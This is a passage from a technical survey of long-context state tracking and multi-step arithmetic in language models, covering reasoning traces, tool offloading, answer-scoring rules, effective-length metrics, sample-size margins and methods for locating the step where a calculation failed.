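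In texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy without thinking was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Across all text lengths and record counts, thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The next table shows results for texts with five records.

| Model | 1,000 tokens, at once | 1,000 tokens, thinking | 20,000 tokens, at once | 20,000 tokens, thinking |
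|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 97% | 17% | 70% |
| Nemotron 3 4B | 47% | 97% | 13% | 73% |
| Nemotron Nano v2 9B | 40% | 100% | 3% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 37% | 100% | 33% | 43% |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the margin of error can be as large as 18 points. With thinking, the models nearly solved the task in short texts, but all four did worse in long ones. Shan and colleagues suggest that models are slightly more likely to miss each record in a long text and that these errors add up over the list, as they do over the moves in a long log.

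The team then looked at attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. When the models answered at once, certain parts of the network, just before the answer, spread their attention over nearly all the records. The resulting activations were blurred, and a simple classifier could identify a record's position (fourth or fifth, for example) from Qwen's activations at that record in only 46% of cases. When Qwen listed the records in its written steps, attention just before each item settled mainly on the next record in the text, and the same kind of classifier identified the position in 98% of cases.

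Several interventions support this account. Switching off the parts that attend to the next record made the models fail to write the next item more often, by 60 percentage points for Qwen and 80 for Gemma. Switching off random parts in the same layers had a much smaller effect. By the time the models were about to give the final count, they were evidently counting from their own written list. Erasing the activations of the original records at that point made no difference to accuracy, but erasing those of the list reduced it from 97% to 1% for Qwen and from 70% to 15% for Gemma.

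In another experiment, the team used lists without numbers and copied the activations from the end of one item to the end of the item before it. For example, if the fourth item's activations replace the third's, a model that keeps an internal count should skip the fourth record and go on to the fifth. Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the team left the activations unchanged. Shan and colleagues see this as evidence of an internal counter. But the copied activations also contain information about the record itself, as they acknowledge, so the model may instead have searched for whatever followed that record.

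A multi-step calculation probably benefits in a similar way. Once a model has written "B = 42", it can search for a sentence that uses B. But counting doesn't test the whole process, because a miscounted list contains no wrong intermediate value that later steps could use.

### Longer thinking and a second reading

Thinking models can apply the same method to much longer problems if their token budget is large enough. Lee wrote documents in which five people repeatedly swap rooms, two at a time, and asked where everyone ended up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right about all five documents with 1,000 swaps and missed one of the ten shorter ones. It used a median of about 3,100 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap. At that rate, the budget of about 16,000 tokens in the LEAPS tests would run out after 500 to 600 swaps.

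Further reasoning after the text can't change how the model processed the text, because activations at each token don't depend on later tokens. If the reasoning reveals late on that a certain name matters, the model has already processed every mention of that name in the text without that information. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) tries to get around this by having the model read the text again with its earlier reasoning placed in front.

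Zou and Tang support the idea with an argument about memory. Suppose a log moves items among 16 slots, and a reader has to say where one item ends up. A reader who knows in advance which item to follow only needs to remember its current slot, which takes 4 bits. A reader who doesn't know has to remember where an item from each of the 16 starting slots would be, which takes up to 16 × 4 = 64 bits. In general, if identifying a slot takes b bits, the first reader needs b bits and the second needs up to b × 2ᵇ. These figures describe a much more restricted reader than a transformer, which can look back at the text while it reasons, and Zou and Tang treat the argument only as motivation.

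In the experiment, each of three models first attempted a problem five times. The model then received all five records of its reasoning, shortened where necessary, either before or after the text. One task, from GraphWalks, gave a list of links about 256,000 tokens long and asked which points linked to a given point. The table gives the share of completely correct answers.

| Model | First reading | Earlier reasoning after the text | Earlier reasoning before the text |
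|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 29.2% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.4% | 83.2% | 100.0% |

Across all models, tasks and scoring methods, putting the reasoning first gave the better result in 26 of 27 comparisons. Both versions used the same reasoning and the same text, so the difference comes from the order. The comparison with the first reading is less fair, because the second answer draws on five earlier attempts. GraphWalks involves no arithmetic or changing values, so it is unclear how much a second reading would help with a long calculation. If a test allows a second reading, the test-maker should report the number of readings along with the generation budget.

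### Handing the calculation to a program

A model that can run code can leave the calculation to a program. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared written steps with tool use in twelve models. In the main test, a model receives a starting arrangement and a target, and must give a series of permitted moves from one to the other. The models got 17% to 42% right with written steps and 76% to 94% with tools.

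We can learn little from the size of this gap about tests in which the text lists all the changes, because in these puzzles the model first has to discover the right moves. A simple search program can do that in less than a tenth of a second by trying out possibilities, so the tool does the searching as well as the tracking. A fairer comparison for a long-context test would be to give the model the moves and ask only for the result.

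A program can also keep a record while the model reads. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) does this for questions such as how many different users reported an error. A simple tally would count a user again each time the name reappeared. Instead, the software turns each name into a fixed code, which selects one of 2,048 small counters and determines a value for it. Each counter keeps the highest value it has received, so a repeated name changes nothing. At the end, the program uses the counters to estimate the number of different names.

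The record takes up 2 kilobytes however long the text is. In a test with a million entries, its estimates were wrong by 1.6% on average. On 174 problems that required such an estimate for further reasoning, the method beat direct answers by 63 percentage points for a Qwen model and 56 for Gemma 4. It beat written steps by 61 points for Qwen and 63 for Gemma, so written steps helped Qwen only slightly and made Gemma worse. An error of 1.6% is acceptable for many questions about a log, but the estimate would count as wrong in a test that requires an exact total.

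To keep an exact record, Lee's system divides the text into pieces of 50 lines, asks the model to list the two people who swap rooms in each line, and has a program apply the swaps in order. Lee tested seven models with and without the system. All seven solved all five 1,000-swap documents with it, including four models that had solved none of them alone. For Sonnet 5.5, which could already solve them alone, the system cut the median time per document from 136 to 10 seconds and the average cost from 33 to 15 cents.

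The method depends on the model reading every line correctly. Two models with 4 billion parameters misread one or two swaps out of about 5,000, and each solved only three of the five longest documents. Because the model sees only 50 lines at a time, its score no longer measures how it handles a long context.

### Limits of design, budget and training

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that the failures without tools come mainly from the way transformers work. In their account, attention spreads out as the written steps accumulate, so errors become more likely with each step. They put the chance of completing m steps without an error at no more than

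exp(−ε₀m − g × m(m + 1) / 2)

where ε₀ is the initial error rate and g is the amount by which it grows with each step. Their figures for GPT-4o correspond to an initial rate of about 2% that grows by 0.1 percentage points per step. The formula then gives 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22, 34% for 30 and 10% for 50. This is close to the model's measured accuracy, which was 78% at 10 steps and 34% at 30. A constant error rate that gave 78% at 10 steps would still give 47% at 30.

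They chose the values to fit the same accuracy curve, so the good match is not independent evidence. The match supports a rising error rate, as the GSM-∞ results did, but not a particular cause. Puzzles that need more moves are also harder to search, which could produce the same curve. The attention measurements explain only about 11% of the growth that the formula needs, and the rest is an assumption. They estimate that attention can carry about 18,000 bits in a single layer, while an arrangement of 16 items takes only 44, and conclude that total capacity does not limit the models.

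Guo, Wu and Yiu's stronger argument is that training helped little. If the models had merely learned to reason for too short or too long a time, training them on solutions of the right length should help. It raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and encouraging longer answers raised it by 0.8. This counts against the rival explanation, but a different kind of training might still succeed. Guo, Wu and Yiu also set the thresholds for what that explanation would predict themselves, so the result is less decisive than a failed prediction by its supporters would have been.

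The theoretical results behind StateBench don't settle the question either, because the barrier they describe applies to transformers that answer without written steps. Recent models can also follow far more than 30 changes. Without tools, Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five of Lee's documents with 1,000 swaps. Five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%, but a model with a firm limit near 30 steps could hardly have solved even one of the documents that required tracking. (In one of the five, everyone ended up back in their original room.)

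Lee also ran StateBench problems with a known output limit, which helps explain the failures Petty and colleagues reported. The texts were about 32,000 tokens long, and the models could write up to 16,384 tokens.

| Model and kind of change | Correct without tools | Reached the output limit | Correct with the swaps or updates left to a program | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, computed from itself | 17 of 30 | 13 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
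| Opus 5.5, swapped | 4 of 30 | 24 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, computed from itself | 1 of 30 | 2 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swapped | 0 of 30 | 4 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

On problems where values change by stated amounts, Opus 5.5 was right every time it finished, so its low score came from running out of budget. On swap problems, it was right in only 3 of the 6 cases it finished, which is too few to tell whether the budget was also the cause there. GPT-6 Sol usually finished but was still wrong. With four times the budget and high reasoning effort, it solved only 4 of the stated-amount problems and 1 swap problem.

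Budget therefore can't explain Sol's failures. Neither can the theoretical barrier, since Sol did almost as badly on running totals, which transformers can in principle handle even without written steps. The most likely cause is how the model has learned to approach such problems. On the longest documents, another model in Lee's tests, Qwen3.5-397B, answered with the starting rooms, which looks more like not attempting the task than losing track partway through.

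A small experiment by Shan and colleagues shows that models with the same design can differ greatly in accuracy depending on how they are trained. They trained two identical four-layer transformers to count certain letters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. The one that learned to list the letters before giving the count reached 95% accuracy, while the one that learned to give only the count levelled off at 21%.

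### Whether a test without code is useful

A program can easily solve many of these problems. Lee's short text-matching rule, combined with a program to apply the swaps, gave the right answer for all 15 room-swap documents in the main test, taking 0.26 milliseconds for each of the longest. A company with such a log has no reason to ask a language model to track it unaided. Zhang and colleagues also said that an interpreter would easily solve another ∞Bench task, which asks models to work out the results of Python functions, but that they wanted to test whether a model could keep track of values over a long text.

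Users may not need the model to read the whole text at once. In November 2026, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, in *You don't need long context*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a command line for searching files and running programs. Regularly condensing the history of the models' work kept their contexts short, usually to no more than 50,000 tokens, with little or no loss of accuracy on tests that included RULER and AA-LCR. Short contexts are also cheaper. For three open models, producing a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

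The case for code is weaker when the text has no fixed format. Lee collected 500 free-form comments from software projects, each accompanying a change to a recorded detail, such as the planned release. A model trained for this task identified the new value in 68.8% of cases, while guessing from how often each value occurred in similar projects was right in 61.0%. A hand-written text-matching program was right in 4.6%. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95% alone and 86% with an external record. Most of the difficulty in such texts is deciding what has changed, so a program that only does the updating helps little.

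A test that forbids code can be useful if its problems require reading that a program can't do, or if it is meant to study unwritten reasoning or state tracking for their own sake. A score from a log of identically worded swaps is a poor guide to how well a product with a code tool would serve its users. For that purpose, the test-maker should allow code and vary the wording as much as real documents do. Misreadings will still lower the score, because a program given the wrong operation returns the wrong result.

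## Scoring, and separating length from number of steps

Even when the answer is a number, a marking program needs rules for which number in the reply counts, how close it has to be to the correct answer, and what to do if the reply contains no number. These rules can change a model's score by many points, and sometimes they change which model scores higher.

### Marking the answer

A reply to the A-B-C-D problem that shows its working contains 42, 37, 51 and 60. The simplest scoring program checks whether the correct answer, 60, appears anywhere in the reply. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) scores several retrieval tasks this way, which does little harm when the answer is a long random code. In a calculation, however, this method can mark wrong answers as correct. A reply of 160 passes because it contains the characters "60", and so does a reply that works out 60 but then gives a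 different final answer.

It is safer to have the model put its final answer between two markers and to read only that. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues did this in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), with procedures of up to 95 arithmetic steps. Some replies contained several marked answers, but accepting a correct answer in any of them, rather than only in the first, raised the average score by just 0.03 percentage points.

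The wording of the instructions can matter more. The prompt in these tests asked for every step, but also said that the output must contain only the marked answer. In one reply, Mistral-7B answered 12, worked through the procedure correctly to get the right answer, 8, and then repeated 12. Olmo-3-7B's answer to the same problem was 42, the number in the prompt's formatting example. HELMET's prompts include two solved examples to make formats more consistent. A test-maker who does the same should check how often models return the numbers from the examples.

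The right tolerance depends on the problem. Whole-number problems need none, and a wide tolerance can mark wrong answers as correct. For example, a 10% tolerance on the A-B-C-D problem would allow 65, the answer a model gets by using C in place of B. When the inputs are rounded, the tolerance should cover only the rounding. For the basketball question from MATHHAY, half a point either way is enough and still excludes the answer based on the first-half figure.

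Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places is a poor substitute for a tolerance. Panda and colleagues rounded both the model's answer and the key to three decimals. Half of their multiplication problems have answers above 10³¹, so a model has to get more than 30 digits right, whereas an answer of 0 matches any key smaller than 0.0005. Models scored 35 points lower on multiplication and division than on addition and subtraction, and the rounding rule may account for part of that gap. A relative tolerance applies the same standard to large and small numbers, but the scores also depend on how wide it is. When the team checked the written steps of Magistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral, widening the tolerance from 0.1% to 1% raised the share of steps before the first error from 52% to 85%.

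Some replies contain no usable answer at all. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, count these separately from wrong answers, after allowing up to three retries. In their tests MiniMax M2.5 was right 62.3% of the time and gave no valid output 16.1% of the time. For Grok 4 the figures were 70.6% and 1.3%. If the invalid outputs were left out, the scores would be:

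MiniMax M2.5: 62.3 / (100 − 16.1) = 74%
Grok 4: 70.6 / (100 − 1.3) = 72%

Grok 4 leads by eight points under one rule and trails by about three under the other. Leaving out invalid replies also inflates models' scores on hard problems, where most of them occur. In the tests by Panda and colleagues, missing answers made up 29% of all failures at 5 steps and 43% at 95. But counting missing answers as wrong treats a formatting slip as a failed calculation. The test-maker can avoid choosing between the rules by reporting the shares of right, wrong and missing answers, along with how many of the missing ones hit the output limit.

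### If every step had the same chance of success

Accuracy usually falls as problems require more steps. To judge whether it falls faster than small errors at each step would explain, we can compare it with pⁿ, where p is the chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. This baseline assumes that p does not depend on earlier steps and that the model never corrects a mistake.

The same formula gives the number of steps at which accuracy falls to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

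n = ln s / ln p

as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it. The table shows what this means for three values of p.

| Chance of getting one step right | Accuracy at 10 steps | Accuracy at 50 steps | Steps at which accuracy is 80% | Steps at which accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 223 | 693 |

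Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of getting them all right. Sinha and colleagues point out that a test of short problems can therefore make progress look slower than it is. In one of their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from a list in one go and be right at least 80% of the time. Under the formula, that corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

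Under the formula, whatever the value of p, the length at which a model is right 80% of the time should be about a third (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32) of the length at which it is right half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this to software tasks, with length measured by the time a person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), however, the 50% lengths were four to six times the 80% lengths, rather than the predicted three or so.

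Averages over arithmetic problems miss the prediction by much more. The 15 models in the tests by Panda and colleagues averaged 63% at 5 steps. If that came from a single constant p, the average at 95 steps, which is 19 times as many, would be

0.63¹⁹ = 0.00015

or about 0.015%. The observed average was 20%.

### Why an average cannot be read as a rate per step

It would be easy to conclude that models make fewer errors as they go along. But an average over different models can look like this even if each of them follows the formula exactly. Take three imaginary models:

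| Chance of getting one step right | Accuracy at 5 steps | Accuracy at 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 62% |
| 95% | 77% | 1% |
| 68% | 15% | 0% |
| **Average of the three models** | **63%** | **21%** |

The averages almost match the observed ones. At 95 steps, the weaker models almost always fail, so nearly all the successes come from the best model. The real models differed about as much, with overall scores from 1.5% to 60%.

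Problems of unequal difficulty have the same effect on a single model's curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a common type of curve for success against task length can come from tasks that each have a constant error rate, if the rates differ between tasks. The same curve is compatible with error rates that rise within each task, so even a perfectly precise measurement of it can't show which explanation is true.

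Running each problem more than once helps show whether a model fails at random or always on the same problems. Suppose a model solves half of the problems at a certain length. If it has an even chance of solving each problem on each run, it will solve about 25% of them on both of two runs. If it always solves the same half and never solves the others, it will solve 50% on both runs.

A mixture can only flatten a curve, though, and the accuracy of GPT-4o and o3-mini on GSM-∞ fell more steeply than it would with a constant error rate per step. So their error rate must have been higher in longer problems or have risen as they worked, unless output limits cut their longest solutions short.

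Sinha and colleagues found direct evidence that the formula's assumptions fail. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written steps, was almost always right on the first turn but had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct but were still less accurate when some were wrong. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were unaffected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

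Errors also cluster in written puzzle solutions. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo and colleagues found an error in 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. If one error is enough to ruin the answer, final-answer accuracy depends only on the lower rate, because steps after the first error can't change the outcome. Using the share of all steps that are correct to estimate a model's chance of solving a problem therefore gives a slightly low result.

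Steps can also differ greatly in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) describes a checker-jumping puzzle in which most steps had almost no errors, but on larger versions OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed at a few steps more than half of the time. If a 50-step problem has 48 certain steps and two that succeed half of the time, the average step succeeds 98% of the time. The formula then predicts 36% accuracy, but the true figure is 25%, and adding 50 more certain steps would leave it at 25%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reasonably calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

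### Changing one thing at a time

A problem with more steps usually has more sentences, so its text is longer as well. To separate the two, a test-maker can keep the problem fixed and add filler, or keep the text fixed and ask for more steps. The A-B-C-D text makes the latter easy, since one text supports several questions:

| Question | Operations |
|---|---|
| What is B? | 1 |
| What is C? | 2 |
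| What is D? | 3 |
| What is twice D, minus B? | 5 |

The text is the same length each time. From B to D, each added operation also requires another needle, so accuracy could fall because the model misses one. The last two questions need the same four needles and differ only in the arithmetic, so a drop in accuracy between them can't come from the number of needles.

Adding filler is difficult because the choice of filler affects the result. In one experiment, Du and colleagues went further than using blank spaces. They hid the filler from the model's attention but still counted its positions, so the model could use only the problem, with a gap of up to 30,000 positions in the middle. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone reduces accuracy.

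Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the hidden-filler method and compared it with visible filler. The models had to retrieve a number from sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, but only about half of the time when the same text was hidden. The gap left by the hidden text seems to cause the errors, since training doesn't include gaps like it.

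Blank spaces can also affect scores. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and 36.0% with the same number of tokens of blank space. Liu recommends a control with ordinary visible text for any claim about length, which seems right. The experiments cover retrieval by models with at most 3 billion parameters, so they don't show that length is harmless in a long calculation, and Liu leaves the question open.

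When the filler consisted of other sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. These scores are weak evidence of the models' ability, because the sentences were random and a long text usually gave several codes for the river, with nothing to indicate which one was right. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens without such a contradiction, the models were right 97% to 100% of the time, even though the other sentences had the same form. A test-maker can use look-alike distractors, but none of them should give a second value for a quantity the solver needs, unless the text makes clear which value is current.

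Zhao kept the first 24 steps of each problem the same and changed whether more steps followed. Each problem gave a starting value and two lists of numbers, and each step multiplied the last result by a number from one list and added a number from the other. The 24-step problems were the first half of the 48-step problems. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had only 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. Accuracy on the first 24 steps also fell in the longer problems on fresh sets of problems and with a different model, gpt-oss-20b.

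To find the cause, Zhao added a version with the long lists that asked for only the first 24 results. In that experiment accuracy on the first 24 steps was 9.5 points lower in the long problem. The change divides as follows:

−11.5 (longer lists) − 1.3 (more steps requested) + 3.3 (different instruction) = −9.5

Almost all of the loss came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens, far too few for length in the usual sense to matter. But the extra entries look just like the needed ones, so the model may have lost its place in the list. In another of these experiments, the error rate for steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended there and 13.4% when it continued. With gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for only about half of the loss. For either model, an error rate measured on short problems would have been too low for the opening steps of longer ones.

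### More items, or more text around each item

Many practical questions require repeating the same small operation on many items. In March 2026 Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on eight tasks of this kind, such as adding up the answers to simple arithmetic problems or counting the positive film reviews in a collection. They used only items that every model had handled correctly when given the item alone. The collections had between 2 and 2,000 items.

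As the number of items grew, every model's score fell slowly at first and then sharply. GPT-5 had the best average, 81.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 80.3%, but every model scored below 20% at 2,000 items. Adding up arithmetic answers was the hardest task. On the other seven tasks, average success stayed above 60% for collections of fewer than 50 items.

The team then attached irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates hardly changed at any given number of items. Across the experiments, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and at −0.37 with the length of the text. When the number of items was held fixed, the correlation with length was close to zero.

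This is good evidence that the number of items matters more than moderate padding, but the comparison is uneven. The number of items varied by a factor of 1,000, while the padding only made the text about 2.4 times as long. The padding also repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, which are easy to ignore. The limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for the collapse on the largest collections. The models could write at most 20,000 tokens, which leaves 10 per item for a collection of 2,000, so a model that tried to list its result for every review would run out of tokens.

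The length of the needle, the passage that contains the answer, also affects accuracy. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) kept the distractors at about 20,000 tokens and varied the needle's length and position. For questions about genetics, the short needle was a single sentence, and longer ones added the database query and its results. Without distractors, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 96% of the time with either the short or the long needle. With distractors, it averaged 48% with the short needle and 73% with the long one.

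Models were less accurate when the passage was near the end of the text, especially if the passage was short. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94% at the start to 33% near the end with the short passage, and from 84% to 65% with the long one. The other six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, showed the same pattern.

The long passages often repeat the answer, so their advantage may come from repetition rather than size. In the printed genetics example, the location of the gene variant appears once in the short passage and three times in the long one. Under either explanation, a text that scatters numbers in single sentences is close to the worst case. A test that compares short and long texts should use needles of the same length in both and place them at the same relative positions. Otherwise, an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of text length.

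### Effective length

Developers advertise the longest text a model accepts, but a model's effective length is the longest text at which it still scores above a chosen threshold on a given task. The choice of threshold can change how models rank. The table uses RULER scores that *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports for four models from 2024. The last three columns give the longest tested length at which each model meets each threshold.

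| Model | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens | Threshold: 90% | Threshold: 75% | Threshold: 80% of the model's own score at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.5 | 66.6 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Yi-34B | 93.3 | 77.3 | 16,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Phi-3-medium | 93.3 | 46.1 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| LWM-7B | 82.3 | 65.0 | None | 8,000 | 64,000 |

Llama's effective length is twice Yi's at a threshold of 90% but half of Yi's at 75%. LWM-7B scores below 90% even on short texts, so it has no effective length at that threshold. If the threshold is instead set relative to its own short-text score, its effective length is the same as Llama's.

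Yang and colleagues argue that most long-context scores mainly reflect how good a model is at the task in general. To discount this, they average its scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and call the result its base ability. Their measure, LongScore, is the relative change from there:

LongScore = (score at the longer length − base ability) / base ability

On the paper's own eight tasks, Qwen2.5-14B had a base ability of 59.1 and averaged 40.7 on texts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B had a base ability of 44.0 and averaged 36.3 on the longer texts.

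Qwen2.5-14B: (40.7 − 59.1) / 59.1 = −31%
Llama-3.1-8B: (36.3 − 44.0) / 44.0 = −17.5%

Llama loses a smaller share of its ability, but Qwen still gets more right on average. Someone choosing a model for long documents needs the plain scores. The relative loss is more useful for comparing methods of extending a model's context. Relative loss is also unreliable for weak models, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A drop from 10% to 8% is the same relative loss as a drop from 90% to 72%, but the smaller drop could easily be chance.

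The relative loss also depends on the number of steps in the calculation. Suppose a longer text lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. For a 5-step problem, the simple formula gives a drop in accuracy from 95% to 90%, a relative loss of 5%. For a 50-step problem, it gives a drop from 61% to 36%, a relative loss of 40%, even though the change per step is the same. An effective length or a LongScore therefore means little without the operation count, and a summary over many operation counts, such as GSM-∞'s area score, can't replace scores for each one.

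### How many problems a comparison needs

A test with few problems can produce differences by chance. If a model's true accuracy is P and it attempts N independent problems, its score will be within

1.96 × √(P × (1 − P) / N)

of P about 95% of the time. At 50% accuracy this gives:

| Problems | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 |
| 200 | ±7 |
| 1,000 | ±3 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many problems. The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, because it gives a model that gets everything right a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Liu uses, avoids this. With it, 50 correct answers out of 50 are still compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%.

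The reliability of a comparison depends on the number of problems in each group. Chen and colleagues ran each model five times on each task at each number of items, and three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. Their main findings are much more reliable because they average over tasks and models, but a claim about one model on one task with 100 items would have almost no support.

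Running the same problem repeatedly doesn't replace new problems. Zhao's 800 runs at each length came from 100 problems, each run eight times. If a model always solves some problems and always fails others, eight runs of a problem give no more information than one, and the margin of error is about 10 points rather than the 3.5 expected from 800 different problems. Zhao therefore calculated the uncertainty from the 100 problems.

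Comparisons are more precise when both conditions use the same problems. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 200 problems. Both solve 80, both fail 80, only A solves 30, and only B solves 10, so A scores 55% and B scores 45%. If the scores came from two separate sets of problems, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of 9.8 points, making it barely distinguishable from chance. Because the problems are the same, only the 40 on which the models disagree contribute to the uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to 6 points.

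The same applies to one model at two text lengths, so a test-maker should pad the same problems instead of generating new ones. Even so, a test with five operation counts, five text lengths doubling from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 200 problems for each combination requires each model to read about 248 million tokens and give 5,000 replies.

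## Finding the step that failed

It is often hard to tell from a wrong answer where the calculation went wrong. The table shows the values a model would get in the A-B-C-D problem if it made one of three mistakes.

| Mistake | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 37 | 51 | 60 |
| Calculates 3 × 14 as 52 | 52 | 47 | 61 | 70 |
| Overlooks "minus 5" | 42 | 42 | 56 | 70 |
| Uses A instead of B in the last step | 42 | 37 | 51 | 88 |

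A model can get 70 either by making a slip in multiplication or by overlooking the phrase "minus 5". Overlooking the phrase makes D too high by 5, and doubling D adds 10 to the answer. The multiplication slip makes B and D each too high by 10, so doubling D adds 20 to the answer and subtracting B takes away 10. Even 88 has more than one explanation. A model that adds A twice when it calculates D gets 14 + 14 + 37 = 65, and 2 × 65 − 42 is also 88.

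A test-maker can choose the numbers so that the most likely mistakes give different answers. If C were B minus 7, the right answer would be 56, the slip would give 66 and the omission would give 70. But a problem with 50 steps has too many possible mistakes for this to work, and some of them cancel out. It is more practical to give the model part of the solution and see whether its answer improves, or to check the steps it writes.

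### Giving the model part of the solution

The table lists four kinds of help for a model that fails the A-B-C-D problem.

| Help | What the model receives | Likely fault if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Needles only | The four sentences and the question, without the long text | Finding the sentences, or coping with the text around them |
| Equations | A = 14, B = 3 × A, C = B − 5, D = A + C, answer = 2 × D − B | Turning the sentences into a calculation |
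| Correct values up to a certain step | The long text, plus "B is 42" or "B is 42 and C is 37" | One of the steps supplied |
| Calculator | The long text and a tool that works out one operation at a time | Arithmetic |

Giving correct values to the two models that answered 70 can show where each went wrong. Telling them that B is 42 helps the model that miscalculated 3 × 14, but the model that overlooked "minus 5" also needs the value of C. A calculator would help only the model that miscalculated.

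**Needles only.** If a model succeeds when given only the needles, it can evidently read the sentences and do the arithmetic. If it then fails on the long text, that doesn't prove it failed to find the needles. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test with questions about long documents, compares models' scores when they get only the needed pages and when they get pages chosen by a retrieval system. When the system's top three pages included all the needed ones, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the needed pages alone. When a needed page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. But Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when no needed page was missing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

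A test-maker can ask the model which sentences it used. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) does this by requiring models to cite the needles that support their answer, in texts of up to a million characters. But searching for sentences to cite may itself improve the answer, and a model can cite a sentence without using it, as the model in Du and colleagues' example repeated the equations and then failed to use them. It therefore also helps to keep the long text and repeat the four needles just before the question. If the model still fails, but succeeds without the long text, it has a problem other than finding the needles.

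A model that fails with the sentences but succeeds with the equations has probably misunderstood the wording. However, the equations also show which quantities matter and in what order to calculate them, which leaves the model less to plan. They also put all the numbers in the same format. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes recognising a number's value, for example that 0.5, 1/2 and 50% are equal, from calculating correctly. A model may therefore need the equations because it misread a number rather than a sentence. The sentence may also be ambiguous, which is a fault in the test.

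A test-maker can narrow down the failing step by supplying correct values for earlier steps. In a 50-step problem, they can supply the first 25 values, see whether the answer is right, and then halve the remaining range. This finds the step in about six rounds if the model always makes the same mistake. If its mistakes vary, each round needs many attempts, and the results are harder to interpret because accuracy also rises when the model has fewer steps to get wrong. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right would solve 61% of 50-step problems without help and 78% with the first 25 values, even though every step is equally hard. A sudden jump in accuracy after one more value is supplied is better evidence of a difficult step than a gradual rise.

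**Calculator.** A tool that does the arithmetic can't correct a badly set-up calculation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an older result that shows how much such a tool can help. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, scored 23.1 on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, when it wrote out its steps, and 61.2 when it wrote programs instead. But a program also stores each value under a name, so it keeps track of the values as well as doing the arithmetic. The tool in the table therefore works out only one operation at a time.

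The survey also recommends comparing several attempts at the same problem. If a model sets up the right equations but keeps making the same mistake, more attempts are unlikely to help, and it is better to check the calculation.

### Looking up numbers and keeping a total

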